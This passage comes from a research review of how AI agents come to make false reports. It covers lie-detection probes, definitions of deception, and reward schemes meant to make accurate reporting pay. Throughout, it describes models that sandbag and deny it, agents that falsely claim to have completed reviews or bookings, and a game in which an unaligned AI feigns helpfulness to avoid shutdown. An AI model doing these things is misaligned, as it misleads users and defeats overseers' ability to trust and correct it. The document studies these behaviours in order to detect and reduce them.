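A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model can thus give "no" a higher probability after a lie than after a truthful response, even when its final answer is "yes".

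The remaining model was supposed to underperform on mathematics questions and deny it. The probe could hardly separate its lies from honest denials (an AUC of 0.63) until the researchers put an example of the hidden behavior in its context, which raised the AUC to 0.93. They take this as evidence that, without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal. The probe's results also depended on context for their new model, which steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials on the free plan. In some sense, the model may believe it has the goal when talking to business customers but not when talking to free users.

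Neither study tested a model that had learned through reward to exaggerate its work. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to lie by having them imitate edited transcripts, and they warn that lying that arises in other ways may look different inside the model. The closest natural case in the work of Hollinsworth and colleagues involves models developed in China, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four types of probe detected these answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that they had the facts. But the test included only answers that the judge had rated as clearly true or clearly false, which made the task easier.

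### Reading the written reasoning

If an agent writes in its reasoning that it skipped half the files and then reports reading them all, the reasoning is strong evidence that it knew the report was false. One of Cooney and colleagues' models reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then denied it. A judge model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far above the other detectors. That advantage is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had relied on the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs.

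A model can reach an answer for one reason and give a different reason, or none, in its written reasoning. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, sometimes showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that they never mentioned. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers have accidentally put training pressure on models' reasoning several times. If a grader penalises reasoning that admits a claim is false, the model may learn to leave out the admission and keep the claim.

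Smith and colleagues point out that current models are much less capable when they can't write out their thoughts, so a complicated deception would probably leave traces in that writing. But falsely reporting that a task is done doesn't take a plan, and a policy gradient can make such a report more likely without changing the reasoning before it. Reasoning that never mentions unfinished work is therefore weak evidence that the agent believed its report.

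### Which explanation fits which case

The clearest known falsehoods come from tests designed to produce them. GPT-4o gave the same answer to several neutral questions, contradicted it under pressure, and usually admitted this afterwards. The contradiction is well established, but it is less certain that the model thought it was informing a real person.

Williams and colleagues' booking assistant probably didn't misread the error message. Before training, it almost never falsely claimed to have made a booking, and a few rounds of training on approval are unlikely to have destroyed its ability to read a short message. Because every booking failed, the experiment can't distinguish an assistant that knew its claim was false from one that was indifferent to whether it was true.

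The evidence for indifference to the truth is strongest for the shopping assistant, because Liang and colleagues measured both its beliefs and its claims. The assistant was not completely indifferent, since it still claimed a feature more often when the product had it. The researchers also measured its beliefs with multiple-choice questions, which may bring out knowledge that the assistant makes little use of in a sales conversation.

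Some false reports look more like error. Many household robots in *Done, But Not Sure* had only a camera view, and some failed to report even their successes. In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude agents tried to email about 300 charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possible lies, depending on what one counts. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An inflated claim about a product might persuade a reader, but an invented address keeps the email from reaching one. This suggests the agents were filling gaps with whatever seemed plausible, although some claims in the same emails could still have been deliberately false.

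The incomplete file reviews are the hardest to classify. An agent that has opened one file out of 240 can hardly have miscounted. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading very little as after reading nearly everything, which is consistent with indifference to the truth. But some agents disclosed their gaps, and others chose wording that was true but misleading, so at least some may have drawn on what they knew about how much they had read. So far, this is a guess based on behavior. Four of the twelve models have public weights, so outside researchers could run probes on their false reports without waiting for a developer.

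## Whether learned exaggeration is deception

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists define deception differently. Some definitions require an intention to mislead, and others don't mention the agent's mind at all. Knowing exactly what an agent takes to be true therefore would not settle whether its false reports are deception. Four cases from the earlier sections show where these definitions differ.

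- Case A is the simple exaggerator from the worked example, which has learned to add 0.25 to the true share of repairs. Six of ten tests pass, it reports 0.85 on average, and a naive partner believes it.
- Case B is the same agent with a partner who subtracts 0.25 from every report and so arrives at 0.6.
- Case C is the shopping assistant that tells a buyer a phone has 5G when its product table lists the feature as unknown.
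- Case D is the coding agent that opened 175 of 221 modules and wrote that it had read them all.

### Meaning to cause a false belief

Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary defines deceiving more broadly, as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers find this too broad. Under the dictionary definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive people, and so would a speaker who passed on an honest mistake. "Deceive" is also a success verb, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive.

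The exaggerator in case A consists of a rule for drawing reports and one number that shifts them upward. It contains no representation of the partner, so it can't intend to change what the partner believes. In case B there is no lasting false belief either.

The assistant in case C has no information that the phone lacks 5G, so it doesn't believe its claim is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson doesn't require a deceiver to believe the claim is false, only to not believe it is true. For example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is. On Carson's view, he has deceived her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Case C is similar, except that nobody has shown that the assistant intends anything.

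Case D meets every condition only if the agent knew it had skipped 46 modules and wanted the reader to think it hadn't. That is possible, but we can't confirm it from the log alone.

A few philosophers do not require deception to be intentional. Under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, anyone who causes a false belief deceives, even by accident. Cases A, C and D would then be deception whenever the reader ended up with a false belief, but so would any honest error that the reader believed.

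### Belief and intention read from behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turns the philosophical definition into conditions that apply to software. It describes a situation as a game, with a diagram of what each player observes, chooses and gains. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. It intends an effect if that effect is its reason for acting, so it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been certain. One agent deceives another if it intends to cause the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief.

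The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it either defends or retreats. Its opponent can't see its strength and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 more if its action suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller is attacked and earns 1 point if it retreats, but avoids the attack and earns 2 if it defends. So the signaller always defends, and the opponent never attacks.

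When the signaller is weak, the opponent acts as though the signaller were strong, but would have attacked if it had known the truth, so the opponent has a false belief. The signaller defends to prevent the attack, which meets the requirement of intention. It also defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is strong.

On this test, an agent that makes the same claim whatever the facts are doesn't believe it. A liar and an agent that is indifferent to the truth therefore both meet the condition, and only an honest mistake fails it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in. The umpire would have called it out had they known, so the call isn't deception. The same would be true of a coding agent that misread its log.

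The exaggerator in case A meets this condition too. If 85% of the tests had passed, it would have reported 1.1 on a scale with no upper limit. So when it reports 0.85, it is behaving like an agent that takes the true share to be 0.6. Whether it also meets the condition of intention is harder to decide.

### A definition without mental states

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), tries to avoid relying on beliefs and intentions. It defines an incentive to deceive by comparing what a person does with what they would do if they could see the truth.

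In their shutdown game, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and a human wants to shut it down only if it is unaligned. The AI gains 1 point for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it. It also gains 10 for staying on or loses 10 for being shut down. An unaligned AI that reveals itself therefore ends up with −9, while one that pretends to be helpful gets 9. Both types help, so the human can't tell them apart and the unaligned AI stays on. The AI has an incentive to deceive because its behaviour influences the human only through what the human can't see, and because the human would have acted differently if they had known the AI's type.

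This definition also covers omissions, and even cases where an AI keeps a person from information that the AI itself doesn't have. It therefore fits case C better than the traditional definition. But it assumes that both sides respond optimally to each other, which a naive partner doesn't do. Case A counts as deception only if the definition is changed to treat the partner's trust as fixed. In case B, the developer ends up with the same belief as if they had seen the test results, apart from random scatter, so the definition classes the inflated report as truthful.

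### Signals that benefit the sender

Biologists can't ask animals what they believe, so they need a definition of deception that doesn't depend on knowing. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) says that deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, but that thing isn't true. Under this definition, an alarm call that makes other animals flee when no predator is near is deceptive if the caller gains from their flight, and an error if it doesn't.

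The benefit here is evolutionary, meaning more descendants. Reward has a similar effect in a trained agent, since it makes a behaviour more common. In his book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms compares how signalling develops through biological evolution and through learning, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* describes Skyrms's own condition for deception. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability that the receiver gives to the true state or raises the probability of a false one, and it deceives if the sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

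Case A is deception on both accounts, and so is case C if the phone lacks 5G. Case D meets the biological definition if training rewarded false claims of complete work. If the agent copied a human habit that training never rewarded, the claim is unreliable but not deceptive. Applying the biological definition requires no evidence about the agent's mind, only the training records, which outsiders rarely have.

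Under the biological account, a signal can also be deceptive and still useful to receivers. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by using it than by ignoring it. Suppose the true share of repairs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A developer who ignores the reports and always guesses 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.083. A developer who takes the exaggerator's reports at face value has an average squared error of 0.0725, of which 0.0625 comes from the inflation and 0.01 from the scatter. So although the reports in case A are inflated on average, even a developer who believes them does slightly better than one who ignores them.

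### Speech that ignores the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care how things are and speaks only to make an impression. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) applies this account to RLHF and concludes that confident fabrication by language models is "structural indifference" rather than deception. In this view, training rewards the impression an answer makes, and the result can be bullshit without any intention behind it.

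In Case C, the clearest example, the assistant has no grounds for its claim, and the claim is bullshit even if the phone has 5G. Under the other definitions, there is no deception if the buyer's belief happens to be true.

A reward that is indifferent to the truth can still produce a speaker whose reports depend on it. In case A, the belief reward takes no account of the true share, but the exaggerator's report follows it exactly, always 0.25 higher on average. DeVilling locates the fault in the reward, so his criterion covers this case. Frankfurt's original description is about the speaker, and it doesn't fit well until the reports reach the top of the scale and stop depending on the facts. DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on RLHF doesn't fit well either, because raters notice some errors and the shopping assistant still claimed 5G more often when the phone had it.

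### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the claims in cases C and D are false and that the reader believes them.

| Definition | A: naive partner | B: partner who discounts | C: truth unknown to the agent | D: log contradicts the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No, there is no intention | No | No, the agent doesn't hold the claim false | Only if the agent knew and meant to mislead |
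| Ward and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, if training can supply the intention | No | Yes, if training can supply the intention | Yes, with an intention and no honest misreading |
| Ward and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, if the partner's trust is fixed | No | Yes, if the claim pays | Yes, if the claim pays |
| Biological | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded such claims |
| Frankfurt's bullshit | The reward is indifferent, the report isn't | The reward is indifferent, the report isn't | Yes | Only if the claim ignores the log |

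### A partner who isn't fooled

The definitions of deception agree about case B, but their verdict may seem too generous to an agent that still states a false number every time. Carson objected in a similar way to an older definition of lying, on which a notoriously dishonest person can't lie to people who distrust him. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own definition, which requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of a statement, seems to have the same result. Carson accepts that result for two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same from each other.

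The inflated number informs this particular developer correctly, and a single honest report would mislead them. The encyclopedia gives a similar example with people. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. A statement can deceive or inform regardless of whether it is true, depending on how the listener interprets it.

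Firefly mimicry is a hard case for this reasoning. Some predators imitate the mating flash of the firefly species they eat. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a hypothetical in which the prey adapt and treat the flash as coming from either a mate or a predator. They no longer update in the wrong direction, so the essay raises the question of whether the flash is still deceptive. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis regard mimicry as a prototypical case of deception and offer a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead its victim.

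In case B the developer can undo the exaggeration, unlike the firefly's prey. Once a cap on the scale makes assistants with eight, nine and ten repairs all report 1.0, the developer can't undo it either. Suppose every number of repairs from zero to ten is equally likely. A developer who knows this and reads 1.0 raises the probability of eight, nine and ten from one eleventh each to one third each. If the true number is eight, the report has made the developer's probabilities for nine and ten, which are wrong, rise as much as the probability for eight.

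Skyrms's condition counts this report as misleading because it raises the probability of two false states. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), Fallis objects to a similar use of the condition. He argues that the receiver in such games knows less than she could have known, but that nobody has misled her. The 2023 definition of Ward and colleagues gives the same result as Skyrms's condition here. A developer who releases the program whenever nine or more repairs are likely will release it after reading 1.0, but would not have done so if they had known the number was eight. Like the developer, the opponent in the war game understands the signaller's strategy and is still wrong whenever the signaller is weak.

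So nobody is deceived in case B as long as the developer can recover the true number. But if the developer forwards the report to a customer who doesn't know to subtract 0.25, the customer is in case A.

### Can selection replace intention?

In case A, there is clearly a false belief and a benefit, but the intention is in doubt. Ward and colleagues test for intention by considering what the agent would have done if the effect had already been certain. For the exaggerator, the answer depends on whether it is trained again.

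If the developer's belief had been 1.0 from the start, whatever the agent reported, exaggerating would have gained nothing, and the penalty for inaccuracy would have kept the average exaggeration at zero. The agent therefore learned to exaggerate because doing so raised the developer's belief. But the trained agent still adds 0.25 when it meets a developer who already believes everything. Agents in the causal games choose their strategies for the game at hand, which corresponds to training the agent again. The definition therefore covers case A only if training and the agent together count as the one who chooses.

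There is precedent for counting learned exaggeration as deception. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that the traditional definition excludes much of what biologists call deception, because fireflies and butterflies evolved to mislead without intending to. Few people would call a firefly's false flash innocent communication for that reason.

But past reward can replace intention only in explaining where the inflated reports came from, not in predicting what the agent will do next. Selection explains why a habit became common, whereas an intention explains a particular act and lets an agent switch to other means when the usual ones stop working. Suppose the assistant's budget now depends on how much work remains, so that reporting less progress would earn it more. An agent that intended to profit from the developer's belief would start to understate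 its progress, while one that had only learned to exaggerate would keep overstating it until further training changed its reports.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) compares a model that has learned to mislead with a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. The comparison only partly fits case A. The trainer chose a reward based on belief, perhaps because it was easy to use, and may never have wanted an inflated report, so a deceptive strategy can arise without anyone having devised it.

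### What behaviour can establish

Shkolnikov argues that a deceptive output is weak evidence of a deceptive mechanism. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. A test based only on those runs would classify the program as a dishonest trader, although nothing in the program connects the concealment with the trade or with anyone's beliefs.

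Language models also choose their words partly by chance. Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on simple questions about a log in front of them, and found that sampling sometimes produced a false answer that the model had rated less likely than the true one. This could happen in only a minority of cases, because the sampling rule usually excluded unlikely answers. Chance is a poor explanation for case D, since agents falsely claimed full coverage in more than half of their incomplete reviews. But a repeated pattern can have causes other than an intention to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and looks for signs of it in reasoning puzzles with harmless prompts. The paper treats lopsided errors as signs of a hidden intention, but Shkolnikov objects that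 they could come from ordinary limits of ability, and that nobody has shown what the model would gain by misleading the user.

More informative experiments change what the listener knows. In one of Shkolnikov's scenarios, a trading system called Alpha has used an inside tip, and a manager called Amy is about to read its report. Amy knows nothing about the source of the trade in half the prompts and has already seen the tip in the other half. Concealment has no effect on profits in either version. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A listener's ignorance can therefore cause a model to hide something, which is much closer to intention than a false output alone.

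The effect was 59 and 25 points when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when they were framed negatively. Other results don't fit well with the idea that the models were following a plan. Telling Alpha to maximise its returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, although Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory. Models given only a motive to conceal also concealed less than models whose prompt spelled out the tactic, by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested two mid-sized models playing a role, and they don't show how a coding agent reports on real work.

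A version of the Amy test would suit case D. Researchers could give an agent the log of an unfinished review and tell it either that the reader will automatically receive a list of unopened files or that the reader will see only the report. If the agent made fewer false claims in the first condition, the reader's ignorance would be one cause of the false claims. The agent should have the list in both conditions. If it had the list only in the first, it might correct its report there either because it had been hiding the gap and expected to be caught, or because it had lost track of its work and the list showed it what it had missed.

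Even a clear result would not rule out a learned reflex. The assistant trained with simulated users learned from reward alone to treat a small minority of them differently, and an agent could likewise learn to associate certain phrases in a prompt with readers who check its claims. Ward and colleagues concede that an agent's beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from its behaviour.

Whether that matters depends on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour. On this view, enough well-chosen behavioural tests could establish an intention, because there is nothing further to find. They add that the method is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because context so easily changes what a model seems to believe. On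 the rival view, a belief requires an internal structure that reflects what the system believes, and behaviour can only suggest that such a structure exists.

### The case for the word and the case against it

Searcy and Nowicki give the simplest reason to call learned exaggeration deception, which is that the costs and benefits of a false alarm should be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly defines AI deception as behaviour that induces false beliefs and serves the system's objectives "regardless of mental-state analogues". A developer who releases faulty software after reading "0.85" suffers the same loss whether the assistant planned the claim or learned to make it through gradient updates. Some remedies, such as independent checks, also protect the reader in both cases.

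This argument is convincing about harm but less so about remedies, which depend on what caused the false report. For example, checks may do little to reform an agent that adapts to its audience, because it may behave well only where it expects to be checked. Shkolnikov replies similarly to Park and colleagues, who define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. He accepts that their definition is useful for classifying risks but thinks it is too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

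*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the earlier search for language in apes, presents the case against the word "deception". It argues that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and that researchers who can't demonstrate both should be careful with terms for human mental states. "Deceptive" suggests motives and plans, so a reader who learns that an assistant deceives may expect it to hide what it has done or resist correction, and nothing in case A supports that expectation.

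However, requiring an accurate private representation doesn't by itself exclude case A. The exaggerator calculates its report from the true share, so in a minimal sense it has the right number and states another. But nothing in it connects that difference to anyone's belief. A defender of the broad usage could also reply that biologists have long called such behaviour "functional deception" without claiming that fireflies plan it, and that if we wait for proof of an inner state, we might never use the word.

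That reply depends mostly on the adjective, which people tend to drop when they report findings to a wider public. "Mislead" is a more modest word. Carson uses it for causing false beliefs, intentionally or not, and it describes cases A and C accurately. "Deception" reasonably describes case D once there is evidence that the agent used its record of unopened files, for instance if its reasoning mentions them or if it admits the gap only to readers who can check.

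### Blame, prediction and testing

The traditional definition matters most for blame, because people usually judge a deliberate falsehood more harshly than a careless one. In case A the agent itself cannot be blamed, so responsibility moves to those who chose the reward, sold the assistant or ignored complaints about its reports. A company that discovers the exaggeration and keeps advertising the reports as accurate may meet the traditional definition, since it knows about the exaggeration and has a reason to want customers to believe the reports. Calling the model deceptive could draw attention away from the company's decision. Even proof that an agent intended to mislead would not excuse the company. Under Shkolnikov's definition, a system can be deceitful even if someone else supplied its objective. He treats the claim that the objective is the system's own as a further one, which he thinks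 no experiment has yet established.

Habit, indifference to the truth and intent to mislead should lead to different behaviour outside training. A habit of adding 0.25 should appear with every reader and in every task that resembles the training tasks, even when it doesn't help the agent. An agent indifferent to the truth should make much the same claims when the facts change. An agent that intends to mislead should be more accurate when the reader can check, and might find new ways to hide a gap after someone blocks the old one. The booking assistant's switch to discouraging trips is weak evidence of a plan, because training produced it. A switch within one conversation, without retraining, would be much stronger evidence.

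The choice of definition also determines what a test has to measure. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes unintentional deception in its definition and measures "belief misalignment", which is based on what the listener ends up believing. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than four earlier ones did, and training against it substantially reduced deception. Such a test requires knowing the truth and the listener's belief, and it would give case A an error of 0.25 and case B an average error of zero. A test based on the definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* also requires evidence of what the model considers false and of a deliberate attempt to mislead. The same agent could therefore fail the first test badly and pass the second. If a developer published only the second result, customers would learn little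 about whether they could rely on the agent's reports.

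## Rewards designed to make accurate reports pay

A trainer can try to stop exaggeration without deciding whether it counts as deception. Agents start to exaggerate because they are rewarded more when they are believed more, so most proposed remedies replace that reward, add to it, or change when agents receive it.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

Suppose the assistant with the ten tests cannot run them and must instead state a probability, *q*, that all ten pass. In cases that look like this one to the assistant, they all pass with probability *p*. The trainer later runs the tests and gives a reward of −(1 − *q*)² if they all pass and −*q*² if they don't. This is the Brier score, written as a reward. Its average is

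−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

= −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the average is highest when *q* = *p*.

If *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and stating 1.0 earns −0.30. A reward that is highest on average when the assistant states *p* is called a proper scoring rule. It works even if the assistant has no beliefs in any deep sense, because training pushes *q* towards the share of similar cases in which the tests passed.

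But this reward no longer makes exact accuracy the best policy if the agent is also rewarded for being believed. Suppose the agent states a probability *q* when the true probability is *p*, and a naive partner's trust adds *w* × *q* to the reward. The agent then maximizes its reward by stating *p* + *w*/2. With *w* = 0.2, an assistant with a 70% chance of being right gets the most reward by claiming 80%.

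*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score term to the usual reward for question answering, which is 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The usual reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses and gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. With the added term, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, its average reward is *p*². The model therefore scores highest by giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly.

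The point for correctness is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that some other proper scoring rules allow this even when the model also gets a point for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, sets no limit on the penalty for confident errors. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

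The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each group.

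| Reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims complete confidence would have an error of 0.37. Asking the correctness-trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But even the model trained with the Brier score remained too confident on unfamiliar tasks. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

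A low calibration error is also little help in judging any single answer. A model that stated 62% confidence every time would have almost no calibration error on the trained task, but its stated confidence would not help a developer tell which answers to trust. Its average squared error would be 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21.

The method needs a correct answer for every statement it scores. A log could show whether "I read all 240 files" is true, but not whether "the design will be easy to maintain" is, so an assistant can stop exaggerating the first kind of claim and exaggerate the second kind instead.

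### When only the chosen option gets a score

Scoring rules also become less reliable when a forecast influences what happens next. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) studied this with small agents and two urns. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn are red, compared with one third in a bad urn. Each agent draws a ball, sees the current probability that each urn is good, and reports new probabilities. A decision-maker then picks an urn and learns only that urn's type.

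An agent's score depends on how much it improved the previous forecast for the chosen urn. Suppose the decision-maker always chooses the urn with the higher forecast. The forecasts stand at 50% for urn 1 and 70% for urn 2, and the agent draws a red ball from urn 1, which makes the correct forecast for that urn 67%. If the agent reports only this, the decision-maker chooses urn 2 and the agent scores zero. If it also lowers the forecast for urn 2 to 60%, the decision-maker chooses urn 1 and the agent scores 0.057 on average for improving that forecast. The false 60% doesn't reduce its score, because nobody opens urn 2.

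Wang and Pfeiffer trained such agents with a policy gradient, drawing each report from a bell curve as in the earlier worked example. Most single agents learned to report accurately even though they could have earned more by misreporting. Some learned to underreport the other urn, but only after drawing a red ball. After a blue ball, the agent would have to lower the other forecast much further to change the choice, and smaller reductions only lowered its score. Gradient updates rarely get an agent past a gap like that, just as they rarely lead it to a false "done" that it almost never tries.

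When three agents reported in turn, the first raised its forecasts for both urns. This makes sense because an urn is more likely to be good if the later agents' evidence led the decision-maker to choose it. The later agents corrected these inflated forecasts, so the final forecasts were fairly accurate, but the first agent received far more reward than the others.

The remedy is to choose partly at random. In the main simulations, the decision-maker picked the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10%, then divided each score by the probability of the choice. A score from the less likely urn was therefore multiplied by ten. In the example, lowering urn 2 to 60% would now lose the agent 0.022 on average. The agents' errors fell close to zero, whether 3 or 15 of them shared the information, but the decision-maker had to pick the worse-looking urn one time in ten.

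Developers face the same problem if they try only the repair their assistant recommends, because they never find out whether the assistant was wrong about the repair it advised against.

### Waiting for the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat is relying on a prediction about the product, which the assistant can influence. Once the product arrives, the customer can see whether it has the feature they wanted, whatever the assistant claimed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collected feedback after the purchase in *RLHS*, which came before their study of unsupported claims.

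Waiting for thousands of real deliveries would be slow, so the researchers simulated them. One language model played customers who talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and learned whether the product met their requirement. The simulated customers then compared pairs of these experiences, and the researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of the comparisons. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

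In the test, 200 recruits each received a randomly assigned assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
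| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the chat would have found the two assistants almost equally good, even though customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared replies, so the study measures the effect of the answers and not of a free conversation.

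Delayed feedback corrects only the mistakes that users discover. In this test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have complained if an assistant had wrongly said that no television had the required resolution. The booking assistant that talked users out of their trips would also go uncorrected, since a user who stays at home never finds out that the booking failed.

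Simulating the consequences also requires knowing the truth, which the researchers did because they had written the product tables themselves. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate, provided the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. That condition would be hard to meet for a coding assistant. If the assistant reported "all ten tests pass" and the simulator predicted a smooth release based on that report, the assistant would again be rewarded for being believed. Basing the reward on real consequences avoids this problem, but a bug may appear only after the company has replaced the model.

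### Charging for the reader's mistakes

A trainer who knows the truth can also reduce the reward whenever the listener's beliefs end up further from it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a situation into separate facts, such as whether a house has a garage, and uses another language model to estimate the listener's belief in each fact before and after the conversation. Its measure, belief misalignment, is the increase in the total distance between beliefs and facts, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

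If a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a garage, and a seller's hints raise this to 90% when there is none, the distance between the buyer's belief and the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the seller said nothing false. The measure therefore includes paltering and misleading hints, which a count of false sentences would miss. It can be negative when a listener learns something true, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how often one misleads.

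They first compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions that their maker had trained to follow instructions. Nobody told these models to deceive. The figures below are for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Task | 8 billion parameters, base → tuned | 70 billion parameters, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
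| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

The tuned models misled buyers more about the house, where hiding a flaw helps the seller. Abdulhai and colleagues say that tuned models often misled more in the bargaining task too, but that didn't happen in these two pairs of models. In the other tasks, the tuned models misled less. Since tuning changes many things at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase in the house task came from training on approval.

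They then trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on the house task with the misalignment score as a penalty. The score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the tuned model of the same size. The task reward also fell by about a quarter, from 0.52 for the untrained base model to 0.40, though they describe this as no significant sacrifice. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, which takes less compute, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with that instruction still had a misalignment score of 0.75.

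Whether a penalty on false beliefs produces accurate reports depends heavily on the model of the reader. The simulated listener in these experiments takes most statements at face value, so the speaker gets the highest reward by being accurate. If the listener instead subtracted 0.25 from every progress report, the speaker would avoid the penalty by adding 0.25, which would mislead a real reader who didn't know to subtract it. The penalty also covers only the facts on the trainer's list, so a seller that learns not to mislead the buyer about the garage can still do so about the neighbours.

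### A separate reward for admitting it

Sometimes the trainer doesn't know the truth but suspects that the agent does. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the agent for revealing what it knows. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking finished an answer, it was then instructed to write a confession. The model had to list what the answer should have achieved, say whether it had done so, and mention any doubts. A separate judge scored the confession only on its honesty.

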